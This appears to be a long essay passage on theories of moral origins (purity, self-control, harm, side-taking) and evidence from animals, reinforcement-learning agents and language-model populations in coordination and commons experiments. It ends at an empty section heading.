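Unlike the ban on twigs at Dhulikhel, some rules have strong moral support even though they don't seem to help anyone cooperate. Shweder's Brahmin son, for example, cheated nobody by eating meat. Such rules are a particular problem for morality-as-cooperation, because a moral rule unrelated to cooperation would refute it.

### Corpses, cows and kidneys

Commentators on the 60-society study by Curry and colleagues suggested several such rules. Bloom doubted that there is any culture where people don't care what happens to a loved one's corpse. He also claimed that no culture is morally indifferent to masturbation, homosexuality, bestiality, rape and infidelity. He argued that when people are outraged by a man who has sex with a pig, it is hardly because the man is a bad cooperator. Bloom thinks much of sexual morality arose by accident, because people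 misread a disgust that evolved for other purposes. His simplest example is that anyone who walks up to a stranger and punches him in the face will have a lot to answer for in any society.

Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban chose rules that seem to leave people worse off. They say that protecting cows in India led to overgrazing, which starved people and cattle. Bans on selling kidneys prevent a trade that both parties want. Smith and Kurzban argue that fears of coercion, or of discouraging free donation, are exaggerated, so the real objection must be that the body is sacred. This doesn't follow, because exaggerated fears can still be the reason people oppose kidney sales, and those people may care about cooperation but be wrong about the facts.

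The table summarises how Curry and colleagues replied. The last column, which is not part of their reply, gives a result that would count against each explanation.

| Case | Reply | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A punch | People condemn uncooperative harm, approve of punishment and self-defence, and are neutral about harm in open competition | People condemn equal harms equally in all three contexts |
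| Corpses | People moralise disgust when others could catch a disease | People object as much when there is no risk |
| Infidelity | It breaks an exchange of sexual exclusivity for resources | People condemn it as much when the spouse has agreed to it |
| Masturbation and bestiality | In men, they suggest an inability to attract a mate | Unclear |
| Killing cows | The cow may be family, a symbol of the group, a benefactor or a display of wealth | Nothing, until they choose one |
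| Selling organs | Cooperative strategies can misfire when a problem is new | Nothing, until they say which strategy misfired |

The reply on harm is testable, and it fits the finding in ten societies that people largely excuse violence in self-defence. However, someone who cared only about harm might excuse it too, because the defender prevents an injury. A better test would use a cruel act that doesn't affect anyone's cooperation, such as a man torturing a stray dog alone in the woods. If people condemn him, Curry and colleagues could answer that he has shown he is a dangerous partner. But then any cruelty would count as uncooperative, and the theory would make no predictions about harm that a harm-based theory doesn't also make.

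The reply on disgust is also testable, but it fits the evidence less well. Most people would be bothered if a man threw his mother's ashes in a bin, although ashes don't infect anyone. *Moral disciplining* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2022) describes well-known studies in which American and Brazilian participants condemned a man for masturbating in a chicken carcass. Curry and colleagues could explain this by the man's evident failure to find a partner, but people usually pity men for that.

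Curry and colleagues propose an explanation of sexual morality from each of their seven types of cooperation. Their explanation for infidelity is good because it specifies what the wrong consists of and when it should disappear. Others are too flexible. For example, they suggest that people regard monogamy as superior to polygamy because it shares out mates equally. If people in some society instead admired men with many wives, they could explain that as a response to a display of status, which is also on their list. They also mention that some societies have treated rape as theft. This may describe certain old laws, but it poorly explains why people condemn the rape of a woman whom nobody claims to own.

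So far, the reply shows only that a defender of the theory can think of four possible explanations for the taboo about cows. These could be tested if someone separated them. If the taboo marks group identity, it should be strongest where Hindus live beside people who eat beef. If it expresses gratitude, it should weaken where farmers no longer depend on cattle.

### Purity as a separate foundation

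Haidt and his colleagues can explain these cases more easily because their theory doesn't require every moral foundation to serve cooperation. They propose that purity evolved to help people avoid disease and works through disgust. On their account, people who give in to bodily appetites seem "impure", and others condemn them. Haidt and Joseph themselves called purity an odd corner of morality because it isn't about how people treat one another.

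If this is right, people should feel disgust at impure acts, and feeling disgusted should make them judge more harshly. Fitouchi and colleagues, who hold a rival theory, review a large body of evidence against both predictions. The classic studies used acts that would disgust anyone, such as eating one's dead dog. But medieval Christian writers on gluttony worried about people who ate too much, too eagerly or too well, and the food that tempts a glutton is almost by definition not disgusting. When researchers asked participants for their own examples of sinful or lustful behaviour, they overwhelmingly mentioned acts such as stripping, which carry no sign of disease.

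People who say they are "disgusted" by acts such as blasphemy may simply be expressing disapproval. Studies of reactions to impure acts without any sign of disease did not find nausea, a wish to move away or the facial expression of disgust. A meta-analysis and several large replications suggest that making people feel disgusted does not make their moral judgements harsher.

This evidence is fairly damaging to the link between purity and disgust, but less so to the idea that purity is a separate moral concern, since people could care about sanctity for reasons unrelated to germs. Haidt and his colleagues would then need a new evolutionary explanation for purity, because having a good one was among their criteria for a foundation.

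### Purity as a loose label

Kollareth and Russell (2023), in *Purity is not a distinct moral domain*, also reject purity as a separate moral concern. Psychologists have proposed three signs that distinguish purity violations: witnesses feel disgust, the offender's soul is tainted, and it matters less whether the offender acted on purpose. Kollareth and Russell argue that none of these is unique to purity. The third sign is also doubtful because Barrett's team found only inconclusive evidence that intention matters less for forbidden food than for theft.

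Psychologists also define purity inconsistently. According to Fitouchi and colleagues, a review of 158 papers found about nine different uses of the word. Researchers have applied it to prayer, chastity, drug use and touching faeces with bare hands. The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire relies heavily on chastity, so someone could score low on purity and still be horrified by touching faeces.

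If purity is only a label for several kinds of offence, as Kollareth and Russell conclude, each kind still needs an explanation, and the explanations may differ.

### Pleasure and self-control

Fitouchi and colleagues try to explain one large part of purity, which they call puritanical morality. People who hold it condemn lust, gluttony, drink, drugs, gambling and immodest dress, and praise temperance and piety. Fitouchi and colleagues leave out contamination by things such as urine and rotten meat. They note that puritanical rules cover very different activities but tend to occur together in Hinduism, Christianity, Buddhism, Islam and Chinese religions.

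Their explanation begins with the patience needed to return favours. In the earlier example of two farmers who help with each other's harvests, tit-for-tat was stable if the chance of another harvest together was at least 2/3. Suppose the chance is 90%, but one farmer values anything he will get next year at only 70% of what it would be worth to him today. He then weighs the future as if the chance were 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below 2/3, so he does better by helping only every other year. His neighbours have good reason to worry about his impatience, even if he has not cheated anyone yet.

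Fitouchi and colleagues propose that people understand this intuitively, and also believe that drinking, overeating and idleness weaken self-control while fasting and regular prayer strengthen it. On this account, people condemn harmless pleasures because they expect such pleasures to lead to adultery, violence and shirking. The theory doesn't require these beliefs to be true.

*Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control* (Fitouchi and Nettle, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, that tested the idea. *A new dataset*, a chapter that teaches statistics with data from the first experiment, describes its design. About 400 people read about a man called Max, who had recently become either lazier and more gluttonous or less so, and then answered four questions about how cooperative he was likely to become.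 The chapter adds that there is no evidence that eating a lot makes anyone a bad cooperator.

In this experiment and the next two, participants expected people who indulged more in sex, food, alcohol or inactivity to become more likely to cheat. The statistical analysis suggested this was because they thought such people would lose self-control. In another experiment, participants judged that a village which relaxed its rules on sex, food and alcohol would become less self-controlled and less cooperative. But they judged the enforcement of puritanical bans even more negatively.

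The last experiment tested whether people see overeating like Max's as a cause of bad character or only as a symptom of it. Participants were told about a scientific study in which one group had to increase its bodily pleasures and a psychologically similar group did not. They expected the first group to cheat more, which suggests that they saw indulgence as a cause.

The experiments are good evidence that people hold the belief, but weaker evidence that it causes the condemnation, because this part of the result is a correlation. Someone who already considers gluttony sinful may readily believe other bad things about gluttons. A stronger test would be to persuade some participants that overeating doesn't affect self-control, then see whether they condemn overeating less.

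Murray, Amaya and Jiménez-Leal, in *Purity is linked to cooperation but not necessarily through self-control*, accept the link with cooperation but doubt that self-control explains it. The self-control account also doesn't extend easily to the Brahmin son. Fasting might train his self-control, but that wouldn't explain why cutting his hair is also wrong, or why both rules apply only while he is in mourning.

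### Harm that others don't see

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues explain such cases differently. According to their theory of dyadic morality, every moral judgement rests on the perception that someone is intentionally making someone else suffer. On this view, people who condemn apparently victimless offences see them as having victims.

Shweder reported that the Brahmins he studied believe a son who breaks the mourning diet harms his father's soul by delaying its reincarnation. So this case, which helped persuade psychologists that some morality isn't about harm, may in fact be about harm. Gray's theory also has some statistical support. People who are easily disgusted tend to condemn sexual and other impure acts more, but Fitouchi and colleagues cite research in which this link disappeared once the analysis controlled for perceived harm.

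The main objection is that people may infer the harm from the wrongness. A man who is sure masturbation is wrong may feel that it must hurt somebody, and say so when a psychologist asks. Perceived harm would then predict condemnation very well without causing it. Haidt also found that people condemned some acts that they themselves said did little or no harm.

The theory shares a weakness with the reply about cows. If harm to souls, to society and to the offender all count, it is hard to find a forbidden act without a possible victim. But the theory could still be wrong about particular cases. For example, it predicts that a Brahmin who stops believing in reincarnation will stop condemning the son, unless he comes to see another victim.

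The harm and self-control accounts overlap because a loss of self-control can lead to harm, as when a drunkard becomes violent. They differ over pleasures that hurt only the person who enjoys them. Under Gray's theory, a glutton can count as his own victim, while Fitouchi and colleagues expect people to condemn him to the extent that they think he will let others down.

### Choosing the same side

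All these accounts try to find something objectionable in the act itself, whereas DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) start from the bystanders. In *Mysteries of morality*, they criticized evolutionary theories for concentrating on conscience, which controls a person's own conduct, and neglecting people's condemnation of others.

Bloom had made a similar point against morality-as-cooperation. Dogs and rats cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong, so he asked why people don't just like cooperation, as they like ice cream. Curry and colleagues replied that moral judgements feel objective because it is an objective fact that some things promote cooperation and others don't. That may explain why people feel that morality is more than a matter of taste, but it doesn't explain why a bystander should get involved in someone else's quarrel.

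In *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, DeScioli (2016) argues that bystanders often have to take sides because both parties demand their support. Suppose two villagers quarrel and three others must each back one of them. If all three back the same person, the quarrel ends at once and they lose nothing. If they split two against one, a fight follows in which each of the two loses 1 point and the one left alone loses 4.

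If Ada expects Ben and Cora to back the same person, her best choice is to back that person too, whoever it is. There are therefore two equilibria, one for each villager, just as there were two beaches for the fishers with the net. If all three choose at random, they agree only a quarter of the time, and each loses 1.5 on average. They need something that leads them all to choose the same side.

The bystanders could always support the stronger villager, but then he would learn that he can exploit everyone else. They could each support their own friends, but then they would often split into opposing sides, and small quarrels can become large ones. Or they could oppose whoever has done the more wrongful act, according to rules they all know. Then the same person doesn't always win, and the bystanders still end up on the same side. DeScioli thinks this is why people judge actions, and why they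 sometimes side against friends and relatives.

Which rule people follow hardly matters for preventing a fight among bystanders, as long as the bystanders agree on which one applies. If a hungry man takes meat that a hunter has hidden, a rule against stealing makes the hungry man the wrongdoer, while a rule against refusing to share makes it the hunter.

The rule can even be harmful. Suppose the village condemns anyone who kills a cow, and in a famine each bystander loses 2 every time the village enforces this rule. When a neighbour accuses a starving man of killing a cow, all three bystanders can back the neighbour and lose 2 each. If Ada alone backs the starving man, the rule still prevails and she loses another 4 for being on her own, 6 in total. No single bystander can gain by opposing the rule, however much harm it does, because one person can't overturn it. If Ada and Ben change sides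 together, their side wins and they each lose only 1. Harmful rules can therefore persist for a long time, then collapse quickly once people know that others will join them in opposing the rule.

Side-taking is thus also a theory of coordination, and one could say it explains morality by cooperation among bystanders. But Curry and colleagues expect the content of moral rules to help people cooperate in other ways, while DeScioli expects only that the rules will be shared.

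The ethnographic evidence on this question favours Curry and colleagues. If almost any rule would work for taking sides, some societies should condemn returning favours or helping relatives, but in the 60-society study only one of 962 passages described cooperative behaviour as bad. DeScioli can reply that people argue for rules that benefit them, so rules that benefit nearly everyone have an advantage. This is reasonable, but it means much of the overlap between societies comes from cooperation. Rules that make everyone worse off are better evidence for side-taking, if Smith and Kurzban are right that such rules are common.

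An experiment on how people choose rules also tests the two kinds of fairness, which the ultimatum game could not do. One player did three times as much work as the other, then decided whether to divide the earnings equally or in proportion to the work. That player thought the proportional division fairer, while the other preferred the equal one. Smith and Kurzban cite this as evidence that people use morality selfishly. Curry and colleagues say they expect it too, because people who can choose between cooperative solutions will prefer the one that gives them more, so the result doesn't favour either theory.

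In another experiment, people said they were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but they judged both acts equally wrong. Moral judgement evidently isn't just an extension of the wish to help kin. Curry and colleagues answer that evolved strategies are more like fixed rules than calculations of the best outcome. This may be true, but they would need to predict which rules people will follow even when this harms their own relatives.

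The side-taking theory has its own difficulty explaining why people condemn solitary pleasures. A man who overeats alone has no opponent, so others have no sides to choose between. DeScioli could reply that accusing someone of gluttony is useful in later quarrels about other things. But that would make the theory as flexible as the explanations he criticises, unless he can predict which private acts people will condemn.

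### How many concerns there are

If every society condemned drunkenness, Haidt and his colleagues could count this as evidence of a universal concern with purity. Gray would count it as another case of concern about harm, and Fitouchi and colleagues would say people are worried about cheating. DeScioli would see drunkenness as one of many offences that bystanders can use to decide whom to oppose.

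The number of universal concerns therefore depends partly on which account is right. Moral foundations theory now has six candidates, or five if purity is only a loose label. Morality-as-cooperation has seven so far, and Gray's theory has one. If the side-taking account is right, there might be none, only a universal habit of condemning people by shared rules.

The accounts also differ on what the concern depends on. If Fitouchi and colleagues are right, disapproval of drunkenness is a conditional universal that depends on people believing drink leads to cheating. They use their theory to explain why puritanical morality has declined in WEIRD societies. If DeScioli is right, the disapproval depends on quarrels drawing in bystanders who would suffer from taking different sides. A village could then keep condemning drunkards long after everyone had privately decided that drink does no harm.

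## Social animals and artificial agents

If sixty human societies approve of returning favours, the reason could be that they all face the same problem, or that their members inherited the same liking for people who repay. Studying a sixty-first human society can't separate these explanations, because its members would share any inherited liking. Other kinds of agent can help. Humans and vampire bats have been evolving separately for tens of millions of years, and some computer programs start with no built-in objective except to earn a reward chosen by a programmer.

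### Bats that feed each other

A common vampire bat usually comes home with either a large meal of blood or nothing. A bat that has fed often regurgitates some blood for a roost-mate that hasn't. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, the biologist Gerald Wilkinson found that donations among wild bats depended about equally on how closely two bats were related and on how much opportunity they had to repay each other.

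This became a textbook case of reciprocity, although most of the sharing he saw took place within families. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) reports that 70% of the 110 donations were mothers feeding their pups. In 21 other cases the researchers knew how the bats were related, and only one involved unrelated bats. Hamilton's rule could explain nearly all of this sharing without reciprocity.

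Captive bats gave different results. In *Food sharing in vampire bats* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013), researchers withheld food from 20 bats, one at a time, over two years and recorded which bats fed them. The food a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that partner. About 64% of the pairs that shared were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats had ignored kinship. Donors started the exchange more often than hungry bats did, so the sharing doesn't look like tolerated theft. However, these bats had lived in one cage for years, and kinship may matter more in the wild, where bats have more choice of company.

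About four partners fed each hungry bat. How much a bat gave a partner was only weakly related to how much that partner had last given it, so the bats weren't playing tit-for-tat. Their exchanges balanced out over long periods, as they do between human friends who don't keep accounts.

In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) studied how such a relationship starts by bringing together 19 adult females from one site in Panama and 8 from another. Over 15 months, about half of the possible new pairs began grooming, but only 11% began sharing food. Grooming usually came first, and a bat gives up much less by grooming than by sharing blood. As one bat groomed another more often, the second became more likely to feed the first. Strangers in small groups with few or no familiar bats first shared food after 18 days on average, compared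 with 232 days in a large mixed group.

Starting with small favours is a sensible way to learn who repays them. It also reduces how much a lone reciprocator loses by helping strangers who never help back. But nobody had yet shown that bats stop feeding a partner who fails to repay, which the reciprocity explanation requires. Carter and Wilkinson proposed testing this by making some bats unable to donate, and the 2020 study still listed it as future work. *Game theory in biology* is more sceptical about reciprocity in animals generally, and cites a review which concluded that firm evidence of it is rare and that coercion or immediate mutual benefit often explains more.

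The bats are good evidence that lasting mutual help between unrelated animals can develop in a species very unlike ours. They are weaker evidence that the animals keep helping each other because they risk losing that help if they stop.

### Winning at home

Many territorial animals behave as though they followed the "owner keeps" rule from the possession game. In a 1978 study, the zoologist Nick Davies watched male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on a woodland floor. An intruder spiralled upwards with the occupant for a few seconds and then left. When Davies removed an occupant and let a rival settle in, the rival beat the original owner. When he got two males to occupy the same patch, their contests lasted about ten times as long.

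Twenty years later, Alison Stutt and Pat Willmer offered a more mundane explanation. A butterfly that has been sitting in the sun is warmer than one that has been flying in the shade, and warm butterflies fly better. If they are right, the intruder gives way because it would lose. In many other species too, owners may win because they are stronger, since strong animals are more likely to hold a territory in the first place. In the simple game, ownership settles the dispute even though owners have no advantage in a fight, and few field studies can rule out such an advantage.

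Even a true convention of this kind would not amount to respect for property. A butterfly will occupy a patch as soon as the owner has gone, whereas people who respect property think it wrong to take a bicycle while its owner is in the shop, even though there is nobody to fight.

### Cucumbers and grapes

The best-known evidence of a moral concern in animals comes from an experiment that Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published in 2003. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* describes the procedure, in which two capuchin monkeys in neighbouring cages could each exchange a token for food. When both received cucumber, they usually accepted it. When one received a grape for the same task, the other often refused to hand over its token or rejected the cucumber. Researchers later reported similar reactions in macaques, chimpanzees, dogs and other animals.

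The monkey given cucumber may have objected to getting less than its neighbour, or it may have lost interest in cucumber after seeing a grape. To distinguish between these explanations, experimenters added conditions in which the monkey saw a better food but no other monkey received it.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, pooled the original data from 23 studies of this type, covering 302 animals from 18 species. The table shows their main estimates, converted to changes in the odds that an animal refused. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so an effect is uncertain if its range includes zero.

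| Comparison | Change in odds of refusing | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A partner gets a better deal, compared with all other conditions | +29% | −3% to +72% |
| A better food is on show, compared with none | +67% | +11% to +160% |
| A better food is on show and the partner gets the better deal, compared with the food only being on show | 0% | −32% to +41% |

Animals refused food more often when they saw a better one, and giving the better food to a partner made no further difference on average. This favours disappointment over a sense of fairness as the explanation.

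The title of the study is accurate, but "no evidence" is weaker than evidence of no effect. For capuchins, the last comparison rests on only 30 monkeys in three studies, and its range runs from −14% to +129%. The analysis also left out all research on dogs and all tasks in which animals worked together for the food. An animal might care about its share only when it has helped to earn it. (Brosnan and de Waal's own study contributed five capuchins, so it was never going to settle much by itself.)

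Even a clear positive result would have shown less than it seemed to. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that a responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game removes the inequality, because both players get nothing. A capuchin that throws away its cucumber increases the inequality, because its neighbour still has the grape. The capuchin is also reacting to its own bad treatment. No one expects the monkey with the grape to give it back, which would be much closer to the kind of refusal that children develop in only some human societies.

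### Colonies that don't bargain

Honeybees cooperate far more closely than capuchins do. They are eusocial, meaning most members of a colony do not breed but help raise the offspring of a few that do. Yet they have something that resembles law enforcement. A worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that other workers find and eat these eggs while sparing the queen's.

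Relatedness can explain this. Because of how bees inherit their genes, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is 3/8 if they have the same father and 1/8 if they don't. If the queen has mated equally with n males, the chance that two workers have the same father is 1/n, so a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

1/8 + 1/(4n)

With one father, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 3/8, so she should favor her sisters' eggs over the queen's. With two fathers it is 1/4, the same as her relatedness to the queen's sons. Honeybee queens typically mate with ten or more males, which lowers it to 0.15 or less, so a worker passes on more of her genes by eating her sisters' eggs and raising the queen's.

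The hive has monitors who belong to the group, as Ostrom's successful villages did. But its workers have little to bargain over, because a worker can't leave and start a colony alone, and no two parties of similar strength have to agree on how to divide the honey. Bees would therefore have little use for fairness or gratitude. Intense cooperation can exist without most of the problems that, according to Curry and colleagues, produce human moral concerns. It would not be surprising if bees that could moralise held very different views from ours, as Darwin supposed.

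### Doing the right thing and thinking it right

None of these animals needs a moral judgement to behave as it does. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm for instrumental reasons, such as fear of punishment, from endorsing it. Someone who endorses a norm wants to comply, and wants others to comply, as an end in itself. In practice, people follow norms from a mix of both motives.

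An outsider's reaction is the easiest sign of condemnation to look for. If bat A refuses to feed bat B, any change in B's behaviour could come from losing the meal. If bat C, which had nothing at stake, began to shun A, that would look more like condemnation, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because C might only be avoiding a poor partner. The vampire bat studies examined interactions between pairs, so they contain no evidence of this kind. The bees do act against eggs that have done them no harm, but relatedness explains that.

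*Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that the gap between humans and other animals is narrower than this suggests, because much human enforcement of norms comes from simple processes that other animals share. It proposes that people find familiar behaviour pleasant to watch and unexpected behaviour unpleasant, so they are friendlier to those who do the usual thing. That could well explain why a newcomer with odd table manners gets a cold reception, but it explains less well why people condemn familiar wrongs. For example, people usually still disapprove of bicycle theft in towns where it is common.

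### Agents that learn from reward

Unlike animals, artificial agents share no ancestry with us. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually repeats those that bring more reward. In most of the experiments below, the agents start with random behaviour and are not trained on any text, so they cannot have picked up their habits from human writing.

Sharing a resource does not by itself make such agents considerate. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reviews work on simulated commons, similar to Hardin's pasture, where each agent can harvest the resource or "tag" rivals to get them out of the way. Aggressive harvesting increases an agent's rewards in the short run, and agents that learn only from their own rewards can end up in persistent conflict or exhaust the supply.

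Researchers have usually fixed the problem by giving the agents an extra motive. Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing what others did, and Edward Hughes and colleagues gave them a dislike of inequality. Both additions improved cooperation. The second shows that a concern for equality can help a group, but the agents didn't develop that concern themselves.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examined enforcement. Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point for each further berry. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and had little chance of working out which one had poisoned it.

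In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour to the others, who could then zap it with a beam. The target lost 35 points and the attacker gained 15. If an agent zapped an innocent one, the attacker lost 20 points and the victim lost 35. A third set of populations had the same taboo plus a "silly rule", an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

Agents with no taboos never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. Agents with one taboo did, and agents with two learned faster. The second taboo gave them more offenders to practise punishing, and aiming the punishment beam takes the same skill whatever the offence. Once punishment was reliable, agents did better by avoiding forbidden berries. A harmless taboo berry gives 4 points and being hit takes away 35, so eating one loses points on average if the chance of a hit exceeds 4 in 35, or about 11%.

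The researchers divided training into ten periods. The groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in three of them, and in two after correction for the ten comparisons. This advantage had disappeared by the end of training. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), also reports that some populations with only the useful taboo went back to zapping innocent agents, while those with both taboos did not.

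The idea came from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield, which gave a different reason for such rules. Someone deciding whether to stay in a group wants to know if it enforces the rules that matter. Serious offences may be rare, but if the group reliably scolds people for wearing the wrong hat, it will probably also deal with thieves.

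Both might explain the food taboos that morality-as-cooperation does not easily explain. The practice explanation seems weaker for human adults, who don't need years of training to scold someone, but it may fit children better.

The experiment is quite limited evidence of moral convergence. Köster and colleagues chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them. In the 2020 version, they call it a clear limitation that the norms did not emerge from the agents. The useful taboo also isn't moral by the standards of Curry and colleagues, because berries were plentiful and an agent that ate the poisonous one harmed only itself.

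### What the programmers put in

Later work has tried to let the agents work out more of the rule themselves. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent could see who punished whom. Each learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged but did not always benefit the group, and the study examined when they do. The agents settled the content of the norms, but their motive to side with the majority was built in. DeScioli thinks a similar motive drives moral judgement in people.

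*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) tries to connect such experiments with older theory about correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each party does best by following a shared signal, such as a traffic light or who got there first, as long as the others follow it too. The connection could make the computer experiments easier to compare with the games that biologists use.

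*NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden rule, such as a ban on entering certain places. The newcomer has to infer the rule from how others behave and whom they punish. The rules are deliberately arbitrary, so an agent can't guess them from what humans generally consider wrong. This makes it a good test of whether an agent can pick up local norms, but it doesn't test whether agents would invent any.

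The clearest case of agents finding a human solution comes from a different game, in which they had to keep a river clean for everyone's benefit. According to a summary for DeepMind by Koster and colleagues (2022), the agents learned to take turns, as human players did, rather than divide the river into territories. The study they mention appears to be one by Kevin McKee and colleagues (2021), which found that both people and agents cooperated well when they could recognise one another and poorly when they were anonymous. This directly supports sociality as a condition, although McKee's agents also had a built-in concern for their reputation.

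| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The taboos and a bounty for punishing offenders | How to punish, then what to avoid |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Public punishments and a wish to punish with the group | Which behaviour the group disapproves of |
| McKee and colleagues | A concern for reputation | To take turns |

In each study, the researchers gave the agents some kind of social motive. Natural selection may have given humans similar motives, so the experiments are useful models of how human norms develop. But they don't show that learning agents would acquire these motives just by living together.

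### Agreeing on a letter

Language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers now let many copies of one model interact. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied whether such a population would settle on a convention with nobody in charge.

The researchers paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the pair's letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent had a record of only its last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a population. The instructions did not favour general agreement, yet with all four models the whole population ended up using a single letter. With three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds. Larger populations, of up to 200 agents,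 also reached agreement.

This fits Lewis's account of convention. When agents running one model chose between the letters Q and M, they almost always repeated their letter after a match (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). Two agents that behave like this will soon agree, and agreement spreads from pair to pair.

Any letter would have worked as well as any other, but the populations favoured some over others. With the full alphabet they always chose A, because individual agents preferred it from the start. With only Q and M, the same model showed no reliable preference in its first round, but by the third round 56% of choices were M. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this accumulated until the populations usually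 settled on M. Testing agents one at a time in their first round would not have revealed this bias towards M.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. Among the models, the share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the minority had to displace. The two extremes aren't quite comparable, because the 2% was a single agent in a population of 48 where the other agents could remember only three rounds and so forgot the old convention more easily. In one model, the population abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

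The experiment shows that a shared rule can arise from local interactions between agents that aren't human. It is weaker evidence about moral concerns, because no agent could gain by breaking the convention and there was nobody to condemn. Every agent in a population was also a copy of the same model, and copies should be able to predict each other's choices more easily than strangers can.

### Fishing with language models

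A shared resource gives agents a reason to cheat. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute a river. Much of the later work on the subject builds on it. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five agents decide privately each month how much to take, and the resource collapses if less than 5 units are left.

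The fishery holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles by the next month. If each of the five agents takes 10 tons, 50 are left and the stock returns to 100. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 the next month and 40 the month after, which is not enough for everyone to take 12 again. A slightly greedy group can thus destroy the fishery within three months, and its members may not foresee it.

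Most of the models tested in 2024 failed to sustain the resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Only the most powerful models succeeded at all, so this figure is a poor guide to more recent ones, which may well do better. When the researchers disturbed a cooperating group, its members' shares became less equal and cooperation sometimes collapsed.

One helpful change was to tell agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The researchers call this universalization, and it resembles the Kantian preferences in Alger and Weibull's model. But the message also included the largest catch the stock could sustain. That number would help an agent that was bad at arithmetic, whether or not it cared about morality. A fairer test would give one group the number and another group only the moral question.

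Later studies added reciprocity and punishment. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had models play a game in which a donor gives up some money and the recipient gets twice as much. Players had some information about how their partners had treated others. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while populations of GPT-4o did not. Claude did even better when players could pay to punish one another, but the other models did not benefit. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let models choose whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Some models continued to cooperate at a high level, but models trained to reason at length before answering often relied on others to contribute.

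*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a setting closer to the villages that Ostrom studied. Its agents share a renewable resource, propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them. They can punish offenders, and they tend to copy whoever has earned the most. Since researchers provided the procedure for making rules, the more interesting result is which rules the agents propose. However, the agents' training data very probably included writing about Ostrom's work, so their proposals may reflect her findings.

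The differences between models matter for any claim about social agents in general. Vallinder and Hughes gave every model the same game, payoffs and opportunity to build a reputation. If that situation were enough to produce reciprocity, GPT-4o should have developed it too. The outcome evidently depended heavily on the agents as well as the game.

### Answering as people do

Researchers have also asked language models the kinds of questions psychologists ask people. In 2023, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of .95. In the same year, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire to several models and found that they could shift the scores by telling a model to answer as a liberal or a conservative. Both studies used models that are now old, but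 later models have also learned from human writing.

The model in the first result learned to predict text that people wrote, and people write about right and wrong constantly, in novels, advice columns, court reports and online arguments. If its answers condemn theft, they may only be reproducing its training text. The closer its answers are to the human average, the better this explanation fits. The first result is therefore not evidence that a very different kind of mind has reached the same moral conclusions as we have.

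Another problem with the questionnaires is that a model may have learned the items and the typical scores in training. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has been public since 2011, along with hundreds of articles that report how liberals and conservatives answer it. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, which pushes the models further towards human opinion.

Agreement among language models is an extreme case of Galton's problem. Neighbouring peoples with the same rule could have come up with it separately, but language models from different companies learn from much the same text, all of which comes from humans. Finding that fifty models disapprove of theft might therefore add almost nothing to what we already knew from the people who wrote that text.

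Training on human text confounds some results more than others. No human custom favors M over Q, so the models in Ashery's study can't have copied their convergence on M. They could still have learned from human text to repeat what worked, and their training data may even have included the naming experiments with human subjects that inspired the study. The problem is worse in the fishery simulation, because warnings about overfishing are common in human text.

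### An experiment to separate the two

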